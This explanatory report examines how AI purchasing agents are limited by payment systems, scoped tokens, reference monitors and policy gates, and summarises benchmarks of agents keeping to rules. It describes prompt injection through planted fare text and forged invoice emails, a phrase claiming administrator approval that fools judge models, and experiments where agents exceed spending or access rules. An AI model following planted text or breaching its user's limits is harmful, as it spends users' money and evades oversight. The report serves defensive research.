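# Controlling what AI agents can do through external authorisation and payment systems

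## How an AI agent makes a purchase and who can stop it

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to act for a person or organisation, called the user. It can take actions such as opening websites, filling in forms and paying. Consumers already use agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots for tasks ranging from researching products to buying them, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. An agent cannot complete a purchase by itself, because a shop has to accept the order and a bank or another payment service has to release the money. Each can refuse, and each has only part of the information about what the user wanted.

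A user types "book a return flight for at most $200, refundable within 24 hours" into an agent, along with the route and dates. This request is an instruction, meaning text that the model itself has to interpret and follow. It also sets out delegated authority, which is what the user has permitted the agent to do and within what limits. Here the user limits the price and the refund terms.

The agent needs credentials to act on the request. A credential is data that another system accepts as proof of permission, such as a card number or the password to the user's airline account. An ordinary credential works whether or not the agent keeps to the user's limits, so a card with $5,000 of available credit can pay for a $900 ticket as well as a $190 one.

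### Finding a flight and building the order

The agent starts by loading pages from an airline or a travel site. The site's operator can refuse it at this point by blocking the visit or setting a puzzle that software tends to fail. The operator sees the visitor's network address, the browser's description of itself, and the speed and pattern of the clicks. Some agents declare that they are automated, while others use an ordinary browser and look much like a human visitor. The airline does not know about the user's $200 limit unless the agent passes it on.

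The refund condition is harder to check than the price because it depends on how the agent reads the fare rules. In *Scott Kirby Promised Me A Refund*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, a customer asks United Airlines' chatbot for a refund and learns that only schedule changes, downgrades and 24-hour cancellations qualify. Otherwise, customers with Basic Economy fares can cancel and rebook but don't get a refund. An agent that takes "can be cancelled" to mean "refundable" could buy the wrong ticket with no sign of an error.

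People can also plant text in web pages or other material an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes, which is called prompt injection. A hotel review or a fare description might contain a line telling any AI system to ignore price limits and choose a particular seller. A human shopper would find the line odd and ignore it, but the model receives it as text alongside the user's request and may follow it.

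Many bookings then require a login. The airline can reject the password or send a code to the user's phone, but a correct password does not show whether the user or the agent typed it. Banks have the same problem with their own accounts. Hong's *'You don't want rogue agents'* (2026) reports chief executive Jamie Dimon's statement that JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them, because of the security risks. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), an account of a banking conference, notes that an agent given a shopping task could get access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires.

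Next the agent assembles the order, which lists the flights, fare class, passenger name and bags. The airline's booking system returns a price and can reject the order, for example if the fare has sold out. The airline now knows exactly what it is selling, including the refund terms, but the user may know less. If the agent shows the user the order before paying, the user can still refuse it. A user who has told the agent to go ahead alone doesn't get this chance.

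Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open specification for purchases by AI agents, whether or not the user is present. When the user is present, the merchant signs the cart and the user approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen designed to obtain informed consent. When the user will be away, the agent must first restate the task as it understands it, and the user must confirm it. A merchant that doubts it can meet the request may require the user to return and confirm the details.

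### Signatures, hashes and tokens

Much of the checking of an agent's purchases relies on older security tools, such as hashes. A hash is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a longer piece of data. The same order always gives the same hash, but changing its price from $189 to $198 gives a different one. Anyone who has the original hash can therefore tell whether the order has changed.

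A digital signature is a value that a signer computes from data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that data. The check does not show whether the signer read or understood the data.

A token is a string that stands in for a password or card number. The service that issues it records which one it stands for and can restrict the token's use, for example to one airline, $200 and the next two hours. A token restricted this way is called a scoped token. Someone who steals it can do little with it, and the service can cancel it without replacing the card.

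Payment protocols combine these tools. AP2 records what the user allowed in signed mandates, and *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how a hash binds these mandates to the contents of the transaction. This protects the order after the user signs, but does much less to protect the earlier stage, when the agent is reading pages and deciding what to propose. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) cites a red-team analysis, in which testers deliberately attack a system, of AP2 by Debi and colleagues. They noted that prompt injection can distort the agent's reasoning and the mandate it draws up even when the cryptography works correctly. If planted text leads the agent to describe a non-refundable fare as refundable, the user's signature protects an order based on that error.

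### Checkout and the card payment

At checkout, the agent submits the order with a means of payment, usually a card. A card payment involves the cardholder, the merchant and two banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024). The cardholder's bank is the issuer, the merchant's bank is the acquirer, and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects them. In some networks, one company is both the issuer and the payment processor, which the Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work* calls the three-party model.

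The merchant's system sends an authorisation request to the acquirer or its processor, which routes it through the network to the issuer. U.S. Treasury's *How CAS Works* explains that the approval or decline returns along the same path. The issuer checks the available funds or credit, whether the card is blocked or expired, its own fraud rules, and sanctions lists, according to the technical guide *Card Network Processing*. All this takes seconds. Approval places a hold on the money without moving it. The banks clear and settle the payment afterwards, and the process ends when the seller's account is credited and the buyer's account is debited, according to the Philadelphia Fed (2013).

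For the flight, the issuer learns the amount and the airline's name. An ordinary authorisation request does not include the user's instruction or, normally, the fare's refund terms. The issuer can still refuse for its own reasons, and issuers differ, so the same $190 booking may succeed or fail depending on which card the user gave the agent. JPMorgan Chase blocks purchases in which a customer has given an agent the card number, while agents already shop with cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The payments company Stripe gets agent purchases through with a one-time virtual card, which merchants say counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept.

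The issuer can also ask for proof that the cardholder is involved, which for online purchases is done through the card networks' 3-D Secure system. During checkout, the merchant's side sends the issuer details of the purchase and the device. The issuer either accepts these without involving the cardholder or issues a challenge, typically a one-time code or a request to approve the payment in the banking app. The merchant's side then includes the result in the authorisation request. If the check succeeds but the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the issuer usually bears the loss instead of the merchant.

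AP2 allows any party, including the merchant and the issuer, to challenge a transaction through existing mechanisms such as 3-D Secure. The user answers on a trusted surface and can refuse the purchase. However, the screen will typically show only an airline's name and an amount, so a user who approves a $190 charge has not checked the refund terms. A challenge sent to the user's phone will also stall an agent that is booking at three in the morning, when the user is probably asleep.

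Some agents pay in stablecoins, which are digital coins whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar. For these payments, the rules of a blockchain contract perform some of the functions that an issuer performs for card payments.

### Delivery and disputes

An airline can still refuse a purchase after payment, because it issues the ticket and carries the passenger. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that United changed its contract of carriage on 11 November 2026 so that outside agents need its permission to book or change tickets. The new terms also let it cancel bookings that break this rule. United could therefore cancel a traveller's booking even if the card was valid and the payment was approved. United also cites federal rules that require passengers to make certain affirmations at check-in, which it says they cannot delegate to an automated system.

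Suppose instead that the ticket arrives, the user tries to cancel it the next morning, and the airline says the fare is non-refundable. The user can complain to the airline or the agent's provider, or dispute the charge with the issuer. A dispute may lead to a chargeback, in which the issuer reverses the payment through the network and recovers the money from the acquirer, which then takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the chargeback with evidence. The issuer decides whether to reverse the chargeback, or the network does in some escalated cases, according to *Merchant card acceptance*, a guide for merchants from the payment company Moov.

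*The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that US law limits a cardholder's losses from unauthorised transactions, typically to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card. The issuer generally reimburses the customer first. It may then pass the loss down the payment chain unless the merchant can show that the transaction was properly authorised and authenticated. This may be hard to show when an agent, rather than the cardholder, placed the order. The firm expects merchants without an accepted form of proof to fall back on 3-D Secure, fraud scoring and bot detection, all of which can block agents whose users did give permission.

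Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has begun to supply such proof. On 25 November 2026 it announced that it gives merchants more evidence to contest chargebacks on agent orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). Evidence that ties an order to the user's account can rebut a claim that a stranger used the card, but it can show whether the agent was supposed to buy this fare only if it also records the limits the user set.

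### The issuer's approval and the user's permission

Payment authorisation is the issuer's approval of one card transaction. The user's permission to the agent is a separate matter, and the two can come apart in either direction. For the flight, assuming an ordinary card with enough credit:

| What the agent tries to book | Issuer's likely answer | Did the user permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| $180 fare, refundable within 24 hours | Approve | Yes |
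| $240 fare, refundable within 24 hours | Approve | No |
| $180 fare, non-refundable | Approve | No |
| $180 fare, refundable within 24 hours, on a card whose issuer blocks agents | Decline | Yes |

A scoped token with a $200 limit would block the $240 booking whatever the model decided, but it would allow the non-refundable ticket because the price is within the limit.

*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for verifying agents' purchases before settling them, describes a similar gap. In its scenario, an agent holds a credential that restricts it to approved merchants and a price of at most $60. The credential passes every check, the payment goes through and the merchant ships exactly what the agent ordered. Even if the agent chose the wrong thing within those limits, the network records a clean transaction and the merchant records a fulfilled order, so neither record shows the mistake and the dispute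 process has nothing to reverse.

Visa requires providers of agent payments to verify the user's instruction and to enforce controls that reflect the scope of the delegation, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). The paper adds that even if a provider complies, a customer can still claim that the agent exceeded its authority. At the banking conference that PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss in such cases.

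The two permissions can be connected more closely. On 12 November 2026, Travelport, Booked AI, Basis Theory and Mastercard announced a live demonstration in which an agent searched for, booked and paid for an airline ticket. The user approved the specific booking and price before payment. Basis Theory kept the card details in a vault, and the agent paid with a token without seeing the card number. Mastercard's system tied the user's approval to the transaction so that a mismatch would stop the payment, and any further purchase would need fresh approval, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). This resembles the $200 flight example, with a person checking the order at the end. The companies did not disclose the airline or the price, and one successful booking does not show how often the system would catch a mismatch.

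All these parties can refuse, but do they actually limit what agents do? When they let an agent through, how do they recognise that a user has delegated authority to it, and how much? If nobody outside checks a condition such as the refund terms, how reliably does the agent follow the instruction? What do the answers mean for people and organisations that buy through agents?

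## Theory: why an external limit differs from an instruction

A $200 limit written into the user's request works only if the model reads and follows it, but the same limit set in a scoped token applies whatever the model does.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic from external guardrails. Intrinsic guardrails, such as training against a set of written principles, shape what a model is disposed to do. External guardrails limit what the agent is able to do, whatever the model's disposition. An instruction affects only disposition. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of telling an agent never to email customer data without approval. The instruction makes the agent less likely to send such an email but doesn't block the email if the agent tries to send it, whereas removing the agent's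 permission to send email does.

According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), better wording can't fully prevent planted text from overriding a rule, because both reach the model in the same input. Moving the check outside the model helps, but much of the problem returns if the check is a second language model reading text that the agent controls.

### Three conditions for enforcement

In computer security, a reference monitor is a component that checks every request to use a protected resource. The idea goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) restates that a reference monitor must be always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough for people to validate. For a spending limit, this means that every payment passes through it, the agent cannot alter it, and someone can check that it works.

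Coverage is often the hardest of these to achieve. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud systems, requires every path that can make changes to reject credentials the broker did not issue. The equivalent for a shopping agent is to hold no card number, login or wallet that the limit does not cover. If an agent has a capped virtual card and the password to an airline account with a saved card, it can avoid the cap by paying with the saved card.

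A limit stored in a settings file on a computer the agent controls fails the second condition, because an agent that can write code can edit the file. A limit set at the issuer meets the condition unless the agent can log in to the banking app and raise the limit.

Anderson thought testing by attack was a poor way to establish the third condition. If hired attackers fail to break in, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure. Some recent designs use mathematical proof instead. *Tether* (2026) compiles a policy verified in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, directly into the running monitor. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that every action the monitor allows complies with the contract, whatever the agent proposes. The proof doesn't depend on how the language model behaves, but it assumes that the monitor intercepts every relevant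 action and interprets each one correctly.

Reading an action correctly is easy when a payment request has a field for the amount. It is harder for terminal commands, whose effects may not be apparent from the text, and *Tether* treats this as one of its two main challenges. Purchases can have the same problem, as when a free trial shows an amount of $0 but may commit the user to a monthly charge.

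### A 1% failure rate and a $500 cap

Suppose an agent breaks a spending rule in 1% of purchases, and each purchase is independent of the others. It keeps the rule in one purchase with probability 0.99 and in 100 purchases with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The probability of at least one breach is therefore:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

The 1% rate is illustrative because measured rates vary with the model and the task. The table shows how the result changes with the rate and compares it with an enforced monthly cap of $500, assuming the agent makes all 100 purchases in one month.

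| Breaches per purchase | Chance of at least one breach in 100 purchases | Most the user can lose that month under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | $500 |
| 0.5% | 39% | $500 |
| 1% | 63% | $500 |
| 5% | 99% | $500 |

With the cap, we can know the largest possible loss without knowing how often the agent breaks the rule. The cap does not make the agent more likely to follow the rule, and an agent with a 1% violation rate still has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once.

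The assumption of independence is doubtful, because one model makes all the purchases, often under the same instruction and at the same shops. Without independence, a 1% average rate still means one expected breach per 100 purchases, but the chance of at least one could be anything from 1% to 100%. If the agent always misreads the way one user in 100 words requests, and no one else's, a randomly chosen user has a 1% chance of seeing any breach in 100 purchases, but the unlucky user sees 100. If exactly one error falls in every 100 purchases, every user sees one. Attackers make the average even less useful, since a seller who finds planted text that works will use it again. Clustered errors are a good reason to have a cap, because it limits the loss in the worst month.

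The cap works only if all spending passes through it. A saved card or an old subscription can bypass it, and so can a stablecoin wallet that signs payments without checking the user's mandate. If $100 remains and the agent submits two $90 payments at once, a system that checks both before deducting either might approve both. *Agenra* (2026), a language and monitor for agents' permissions, avoids this by deducting from the quota before the tool runs. A monthly cap also resets, so an agent could spend $500 on 31 January and another $500 the next day.

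### What an external limit can check

A payment system can check an amount against a maximum, a payee against a list and a date against an expiry, but not whether a 6 a.m. departure with an 11-hour layover suits the user. Hyland-Wood and colleagues draw this boundary between meaning that a rule can always decide and meaning that it cannot.

An external limit could enforce more conditions if the issuer received more data. The refund condition on the $200 flight is difficult to enforce today because the issuer normally receives no refund terms. If airlines sent a signed "refundable until" date with each order, a simple rule could check it. Other preferences are harder to express as data fields, partly because users don't think of them until they see a bad flight. Hempel and colleagues observe that a user's intent can rarely be fully specified in advance.

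Asking a person to approve the purchase adds human judgement, but the enforcing system can't check whether that judgement was good. The monitor in *Agenra* checks that an approval exists and uses it up, but relies on the reviewer to judge the purchase. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer with a lot of context to read and little time may approve requests without scrutinising them.

### The confused deputy

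A limit can also work as designed and still serve the wrong person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives the classic case, a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's FORTRAN compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

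The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to the billing file, which it had. The lecture notes *Confused Deputy* trace the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and the administrator. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy as a case in which a user without a privilege sends a request to a program that has it, and the program exercises the privilege as a result.

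*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) follows the same problem through a payment:

1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads an email containing text that requests a payment.
3. It passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without the restriction that the user allowed only reading.
4. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays.

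The payment service can confirm which agent called it, but it can't detect that an attacker's email caused the call. The service could meet all three conditions for enforcement and still send the money to the attacker.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes restricting an agent to the authority that everyone in the chain of delegation shares. In the invoice example, this blocks the payment because the user granted only permission to read. It would not protect a user who had asked the agent to pay the invoices, because paying a forged one would then fall within the shared authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that each name one resource and carry the right to use it. A token that can pay only a particular airline is useless to the sender of the email, as long as the user or another trusted source chose the airline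 before the agent read any untrusted text.

### Permitted steps that add up to a violation

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) describes an agent that buys office supplies under two rules: it needs approval for any purchase above $100, and it may not spend more than $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is allowed on its own, but together they come to $270, which is over the daily limit. Checking each purchase separately would miss this, however accurate the check, because the violation is in the total.

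A monthly cap demands more of the enforcer than a limit per purchase, because the enforcer must keep a running total and know which purchases belong in it. Kurady and colleagues note that this total fails when purchases are spread across aliases or multiple accounts. If an agent makes three $90 purchases with cards from three issuers, each issuer sees only one of them.

Checking too early causes a related failure. In one of their insurance examples, a company must refer any account with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. An account passes the check at $210,000, but a later document adds $75,000 in losses and the check is not repeated. A travel-booking agent could make the same mistake by checking a $185 fare against a $200 limit and then adding a $30 bag fee. Checking the final amount at payment would catch this.

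Actions that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination for reasons unrelated to their total. Kaptein and colleagues point out that reading a database and sending an email are each harmless, but an agent that does the first and then the second may be leaking data. Ordinary access control grants or refuses each permission without regard to what the agent did before, so it could let a shopping agent read a user's medical correspondence and then fill in a seller's "additional information" box.

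### Fallible judges and payments that cannot be undone

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which rules a gate can enforce if it must allow or block each action before it happens and cannot reverse it afterwards. The example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. A gate can exactly enforce a daily cap on the total sent to any recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. But a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients requires a judgement about the text.

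For rules without such judgements, Ray proves that a gate can stop every violation without blocking compliant behaviour only if every violation occurs at a definite action and the gate can recognise that action from the history it keeps. The daily cap and the revocation rule meet both conditions. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not, because the confirmation is still in the future when the agent proposes the payment. Allowing the payment risks an irreversible mistake, and blocking it could stop a payment that the merchant would have confirmed.

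Ray also shows that if a rule language is expressive enough, no program can always determine whether a set of rules forbids anything. A program can always determine this for a simpler language that still covers caps, quotas and revocation, which is a practical reason to keep spending rules simple.

Rules that depend on meaning need a judge, usually another model, which can miss violations or block legitimate actions. Ray applies the standard statistical result that, for a single decision, the information available to the judge determines the best possible trade-off between these two errors, and that no combination of judges using the same information can do better.

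The judge's misses also accumulate. If a share q of proposed actions breaks the rule and the judge independently misses each violation with probability β, the chance that at least one gets through in H actions is 1 − (1 − qβ)^H. For an agent that breaks the rule in 1% of purchases and a judge that misses 5% of violations, this is about 5% over 100 purchases and 39% over 1,000. The chance over 100 purchases is much lower than the 63% without a judge, but the judge does not set a maximum loss as the cap does.

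Ray tested how gates of different strictness affect a small agent by rerunning it for 949 episodes per condition, with attackers' instructions planted in its tasks. A strict gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Some attacks succeeded only when a gate was present, because blocking one action changes what the agent tries next. In a separate test of judges, adding a short phrase that claimed an administrator's prior approval raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The judges were mostly small models, so the percentages may not hold for stronger ones, but the limit on the trade-off applies to any judge.

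A monitor that can delay an action has more options than one that must allow or block it at once. In *KAIROS*, a fixed policy settles most actions, and the monitor holds the doubtful ones while the agent continues working. A language model or a person then decides after seeing what the agent did next. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in agents' tasks, this reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, about the same as without protection. A shop's payment system could enforce Ray's confirmation rule by holding a payment until the order confirmation arrives. However, a cheap fare may sell out in the meantime.

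### The case for infrastructure outside the agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents need external systems and shared protocols as well as good training. It compares this with road safety, which relies on traffic lights and roundabouts as well as driver training. Its proposals include ways to link an agent to a legally responsible person, certify the agent's properties, and intervene in or undo its actions.

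Much of this external control would be useful even if every agent followed its user perfectly. An obedient agent will carry out a dishonest user's orders, and a merchant cannot inspect its training. The first version of Chan and colleagues' paper states that alignment techniques by nature do not assure other parties that a human will be held accountable for an illegal instruction. It concludes that accountability and recourse have to come from how agents interact with legal and economic institutions. For instance, an airline needs to know whom to pursue if a booking proves fraudulent, however well the agent behaved.

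In an interview with Filan (2024), *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, Chan called interventions on agents themselves, such as training, "useful and probably necessary". He presents external infrastructure as a backup in case developers neglect those interventions under competitive pressure, or the training does not carry over to new situations.

It also matters who operates the external system. Hyland-Wood and colleagues simulated a town in which agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the system that checked everyone's actions. There were no crimes when the host was honest, but a cheating host let through 71 crimes by its own organisation's agent. A shared record that each organisation verified for itself prevented all crimes in 10 runs. However, two of the researchers had designed the underlying protocol, and the agents had no means of attacking it. Similarly, a spending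 limit run by an agent's provider may protect the user from the agent, but it gives a merchant little protection from a dishonest provider.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people may ignore warnings that come too often, that merchants may resist sales that buyers can easily reverse, and that users may supervise their agents less if they expect someone to undo the mistakes.

### The case for judgement inside the agent

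The opposing argument is that any external limit on an agent without good judgement will be too tight or too loose. If a user's trips cost between $80 and $900, a $900 limit lets the agent waste $700 on a $200 trip. A $200 limit blocks a $210 fare that would get the user to a funeral on time. The right limit depends on the trip, and choosing it takes the kind of judgement the limit was meant to replace.

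When Hempel and colleagues had their monitor refuse every action the fixed policy could not approve, the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. Security was not measurably better than when the monitor held doubtful actions for a decision. Those decisions were made outside the agent, so the result is evidence for having judgement somewhere in the system, but not necessarily in the agent.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that overly restrictive access to payment systems could drive agents to less regulated ones, particularly cryptocurrencies. They suggest starting with norms of model behaviour, such as training agents to refuse cryptocurrency dealings without explicit human instruction, rather than relying on identity checks across the whole economy. If an agent can obtain money outside the controlled system, whether the control covers all its spending depends partly on the agent's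 disposition.

A separate limit for each purchase, such as a $200 token for one trip, prevents much of the waste a $900 limit allows, but someone has to set it each time. If the user does, the agent saves them less work, and if the agent does, it may make the same mistakes in setting the limit as in choosing the purchase. A monthly cap set at what the user can afford to lose doesn't have to be reset for each trip, but it leaves the choice of flight entirely to the agent.

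## Experiments: do agents keep to the rules they are given?

Agents break a rule less often when it is in their instructions, but the violation rate in experiments still ranges from almost zero to more than 80%. The rate depends on the model, whether the agent can see the facts it needs to apply the rule, and how adversarial the test is.

### Stating a rule and checking it

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested ten kinds of rule on agents that call software tools, including limits on amounts, bans on operations at certain hours and requirements for a second approval. Every violation used a tool that the agent had permission to use, so the agent had to notice, for example, that a $700 transfer exceeded a $500 limit.

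A language model wrote requests designed to lead the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, to violate a policy. The agent received these requests either with or without the policy. The researchers also trained a separate guard model, based on Qwen3-14B, to read the policy and block forbidden calls.

| Set-up | Threat episodes in which a violation went through | Harmless episodes with a refusal or block |
|---|---|---|
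| Agent without the policy | 98.5% | 0% |
| Agent with the policy | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Guard before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Guard after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

On scenarios from groups left out of the guard's training, violations fell from 99.3% to 13.2% with the policy and to 7.9% with the trained guard.

The agent that scored 98.5% did not know the rules, so the figure does not measure disobedience. It is also high by design, because the researchers built the test from forbidden calls that an agent without the policy had already made. Similarly, the 14.8% applies to requests chosen to cause trouble. If only one request in 100 were of this kind, and the agent never broke a rule otherwise, it would break one in about 0.15% of all requests.

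The guard checked calls from an agent that did not know the policy, so we don't know how many violations would get through if the agent also knew it. Shang and colleagues intend the guard for written policies that nobody has turned into code, so a simple $500 limit would not need the guard.

### When the agent cannot see the facts

A rule is harder to follow when the agent lacks the information to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. Only HR staff and managers may see one of the files, but its name is "Team Reference Sheet" and nothing visible to the agent marks it as restricted.

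Five models each ran 60 risky cases of this kind and 60 safe ones, and people reviewed every run. Without any stated rules, the models committed violations in 286 of 300 risky runs (95.3%). When the system prompt included the organisation's general rules, this fell to 122 (40.7%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke the rules in 25% of risky cases, GPT-5.4 nano in 85%, and the other three models in 30% to 32%. The prompt also told the agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised all these figures.

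An external check needs the same facts. Wu and Gong built one called Sentinel and gave it complete records of contacts, files and restrictions. It caught 267 of 304 violations and wrongly flagged five safe runs. In a simulation on the designed cases, randomly deleting half of the people and documents from its records cut the share of violations it caught from 100% to about 52%. An issuer has a similar problem with the $200 flight if it receives no refund terms.

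### Fixed checks and task success

Ordinary code can enforce a rule when the rule is precise and the facts are available. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined an existing test of airline customer-service agents. One rule in the test forbids the agent to cancel a flight that the customer has already taken. This rule appeared only in the prompt, and the cancellation tool accepted a request that broke it.

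The researchers added checks to the tools, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the user before cancelling it. They did the same for an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. The agents had the full rules in their prompts whether or not the tools had checks.

| Agent | Runs breaking a checkable rule without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
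| Airline service, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline service, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks, violations of these rules fell to zero. The design guarantees this, because the code rejects every call that breaks a rule it encodes. Task success, the more informative measure, rose in all four comparisons, although the two airline increases were small enough to be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent reads the error message and tries a permitted action instead of finishing with the wrong result.

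Ray's strict gate had the opposite effect on task success, but it blocked most of the agent's calls. Hong and colleagues' checks encoded precise rules for agents with narrow jobs. An external limit seems to do little harm to task success when it can separate forbidden calls from necessary ones, and much more when it can't.

Hong and colleagues judged that fixed checks could enforce 93 of the 126 rules they analysed, or 74%. The remaining rules concerned matters such as tone, made-up information and common sense. One barred the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it, and enforcing that requires deciding what counts as asking. The 74% figure may not apply to shopping, particularly because a language model wrote the medical rules.

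### Paying sellers

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models a wallet and had them buy data from simulated sellers. The payments were real but tiny, often a tenth of a cent. The agents paid in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, through x402, a protocol for paying per web request. Each of the 80 payment tasks had a budget and required an expense report. A program, rather than another model, scored these tasks by comparing the payments with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the report.

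The tasks fell into three groups: 27 on calculation and accounting, 27 on buying data within a budget, and 26 adversarial tasks with dishonest sellers. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Budget tasks passed (of 27) | Adversarial tasks passed (of 26) | Tasks with a payment or budget error (of 80) | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 | 26 | 0 | $1.15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27 | 25 | 0 | $1.43 |
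| Gemini 4 Argon | 27 | 25 | 0 | $0.28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 27 | 26 | 0 | $0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 | 25 | 0 | $0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 | 7 | 12 | $0.44 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20 | 2 | 26 | $0.07 |

The first three models in the table each passed 79 of the 80 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task but only 7 of the 26 adversarial ones, so an agent can stay within a budget and still fail to deal with a dishonest seller.

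Two tricks accounted for 112 of the 141 times a seller succeeded in cheating an agent. In one, the seller asked the agent to pay again for data it had already bought, and agents did so in 52 of 108 cases. In the other, the seller quoted more than its own listed price, which agents accepted less often, in 60 of 343 cases.

In one task, a spending cap would not have prevented a repeat payment. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each had a budget of $0.024 and had spent $0.012 when a seller asked them to pay again for a company filing. Opus refused and bought the filing from another seller for $0.010. Sonnet paid the original seller another $0.001 and failed the task, although it spent less in total than Opus and stayed well within the budget. A program that compares each new charge with earlier receipts could have stopped the payment.

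The client's instructions for this task set the budget and asked for an expense report, but did not mention repeat charges. Sonnet therefore made an error of judgement that following the instructions more closely would not have prevented. Across the 80 tasks, Sonnet paid all nine repeat charges it met, while Opus refused all nine.

Simulated sellers let researchers give every model the same trap, but these sellers use only the tricks their designers chose. A real seller can keep trying new ones, and a buyer may be able to dispute a card charge afterwards. Each model attempted each task only once, and the researchers' company, BlockRun, operates the gateway the models ran through.

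Paying correctly doesn't guarantee a useful purchase either. In a second part of the benchmark, the agents bought live data to answer 76 financial questions, and the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 43. In one case, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna each paid $0.0075 for identical price data, but GLM 5.3's answer scored 87 out of 100 and GPT-6 Luna's scored zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the 12 models tested, graded these answers, though the researchers reviewed every score.

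### Shopping within a budget

Consumer shopping adds delivery fees, discounts and items that have to work together. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese retailer JD.com, tested agents on 291 tasks, such as choosing parts for a gaming computer or ordering a group meal. Each task came with a budget and five or six coupons, some of which could not be combined. The agents proposed a basket without paying for it, and a program recalculated the final price.

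The researchers tested 11 models with and without extended reasoning. Budget compliance ranged from 53.6% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro without reasoning to 87.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with it. GPT-5.5 met the budget in 61.9% of tasks without reasoning and 86.3% with it. Some budgets were a range or a target such as "around" a given amount, so a basket could also fail by being too cheap, and the failure rate is not necessarily the rate of overspending.

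Some failures look like arithmetic mistakes. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.6-27B used its calculator an average of 1.19 times per task, compared with 4.21 with reasoning off. It also made more calculation errors and met the budget less often. An agent in a real shop could avoid some of these errors by reading the total at checkout, and an external cap could stop a purchase that was still too expensive. Neither the checkout total nor the cap would help the agent find a suitable basket at the right price.

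The best configuration, GPT-5.5 with reasoning, satisfied all the requirements in only 61.2% of tasks. This measure is stricter than budget compliance because it also covers the choice of products, the best use of coupons and an accurate explanation. Small error rates add up here too. The agents failed roughly 5% to 7% of individual product requirements, and the average task had more than ten. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of missing each of ten requirements, it satisfies all ten in about 60% of tasks.

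Language models judged whether the products suited the request. They agreed with human reviewers on at least 97% of 700 decisions, but all 700 came from 30 responses by one model, so agreement could be lower for other models' responses.

### When a target conflicts with a rule

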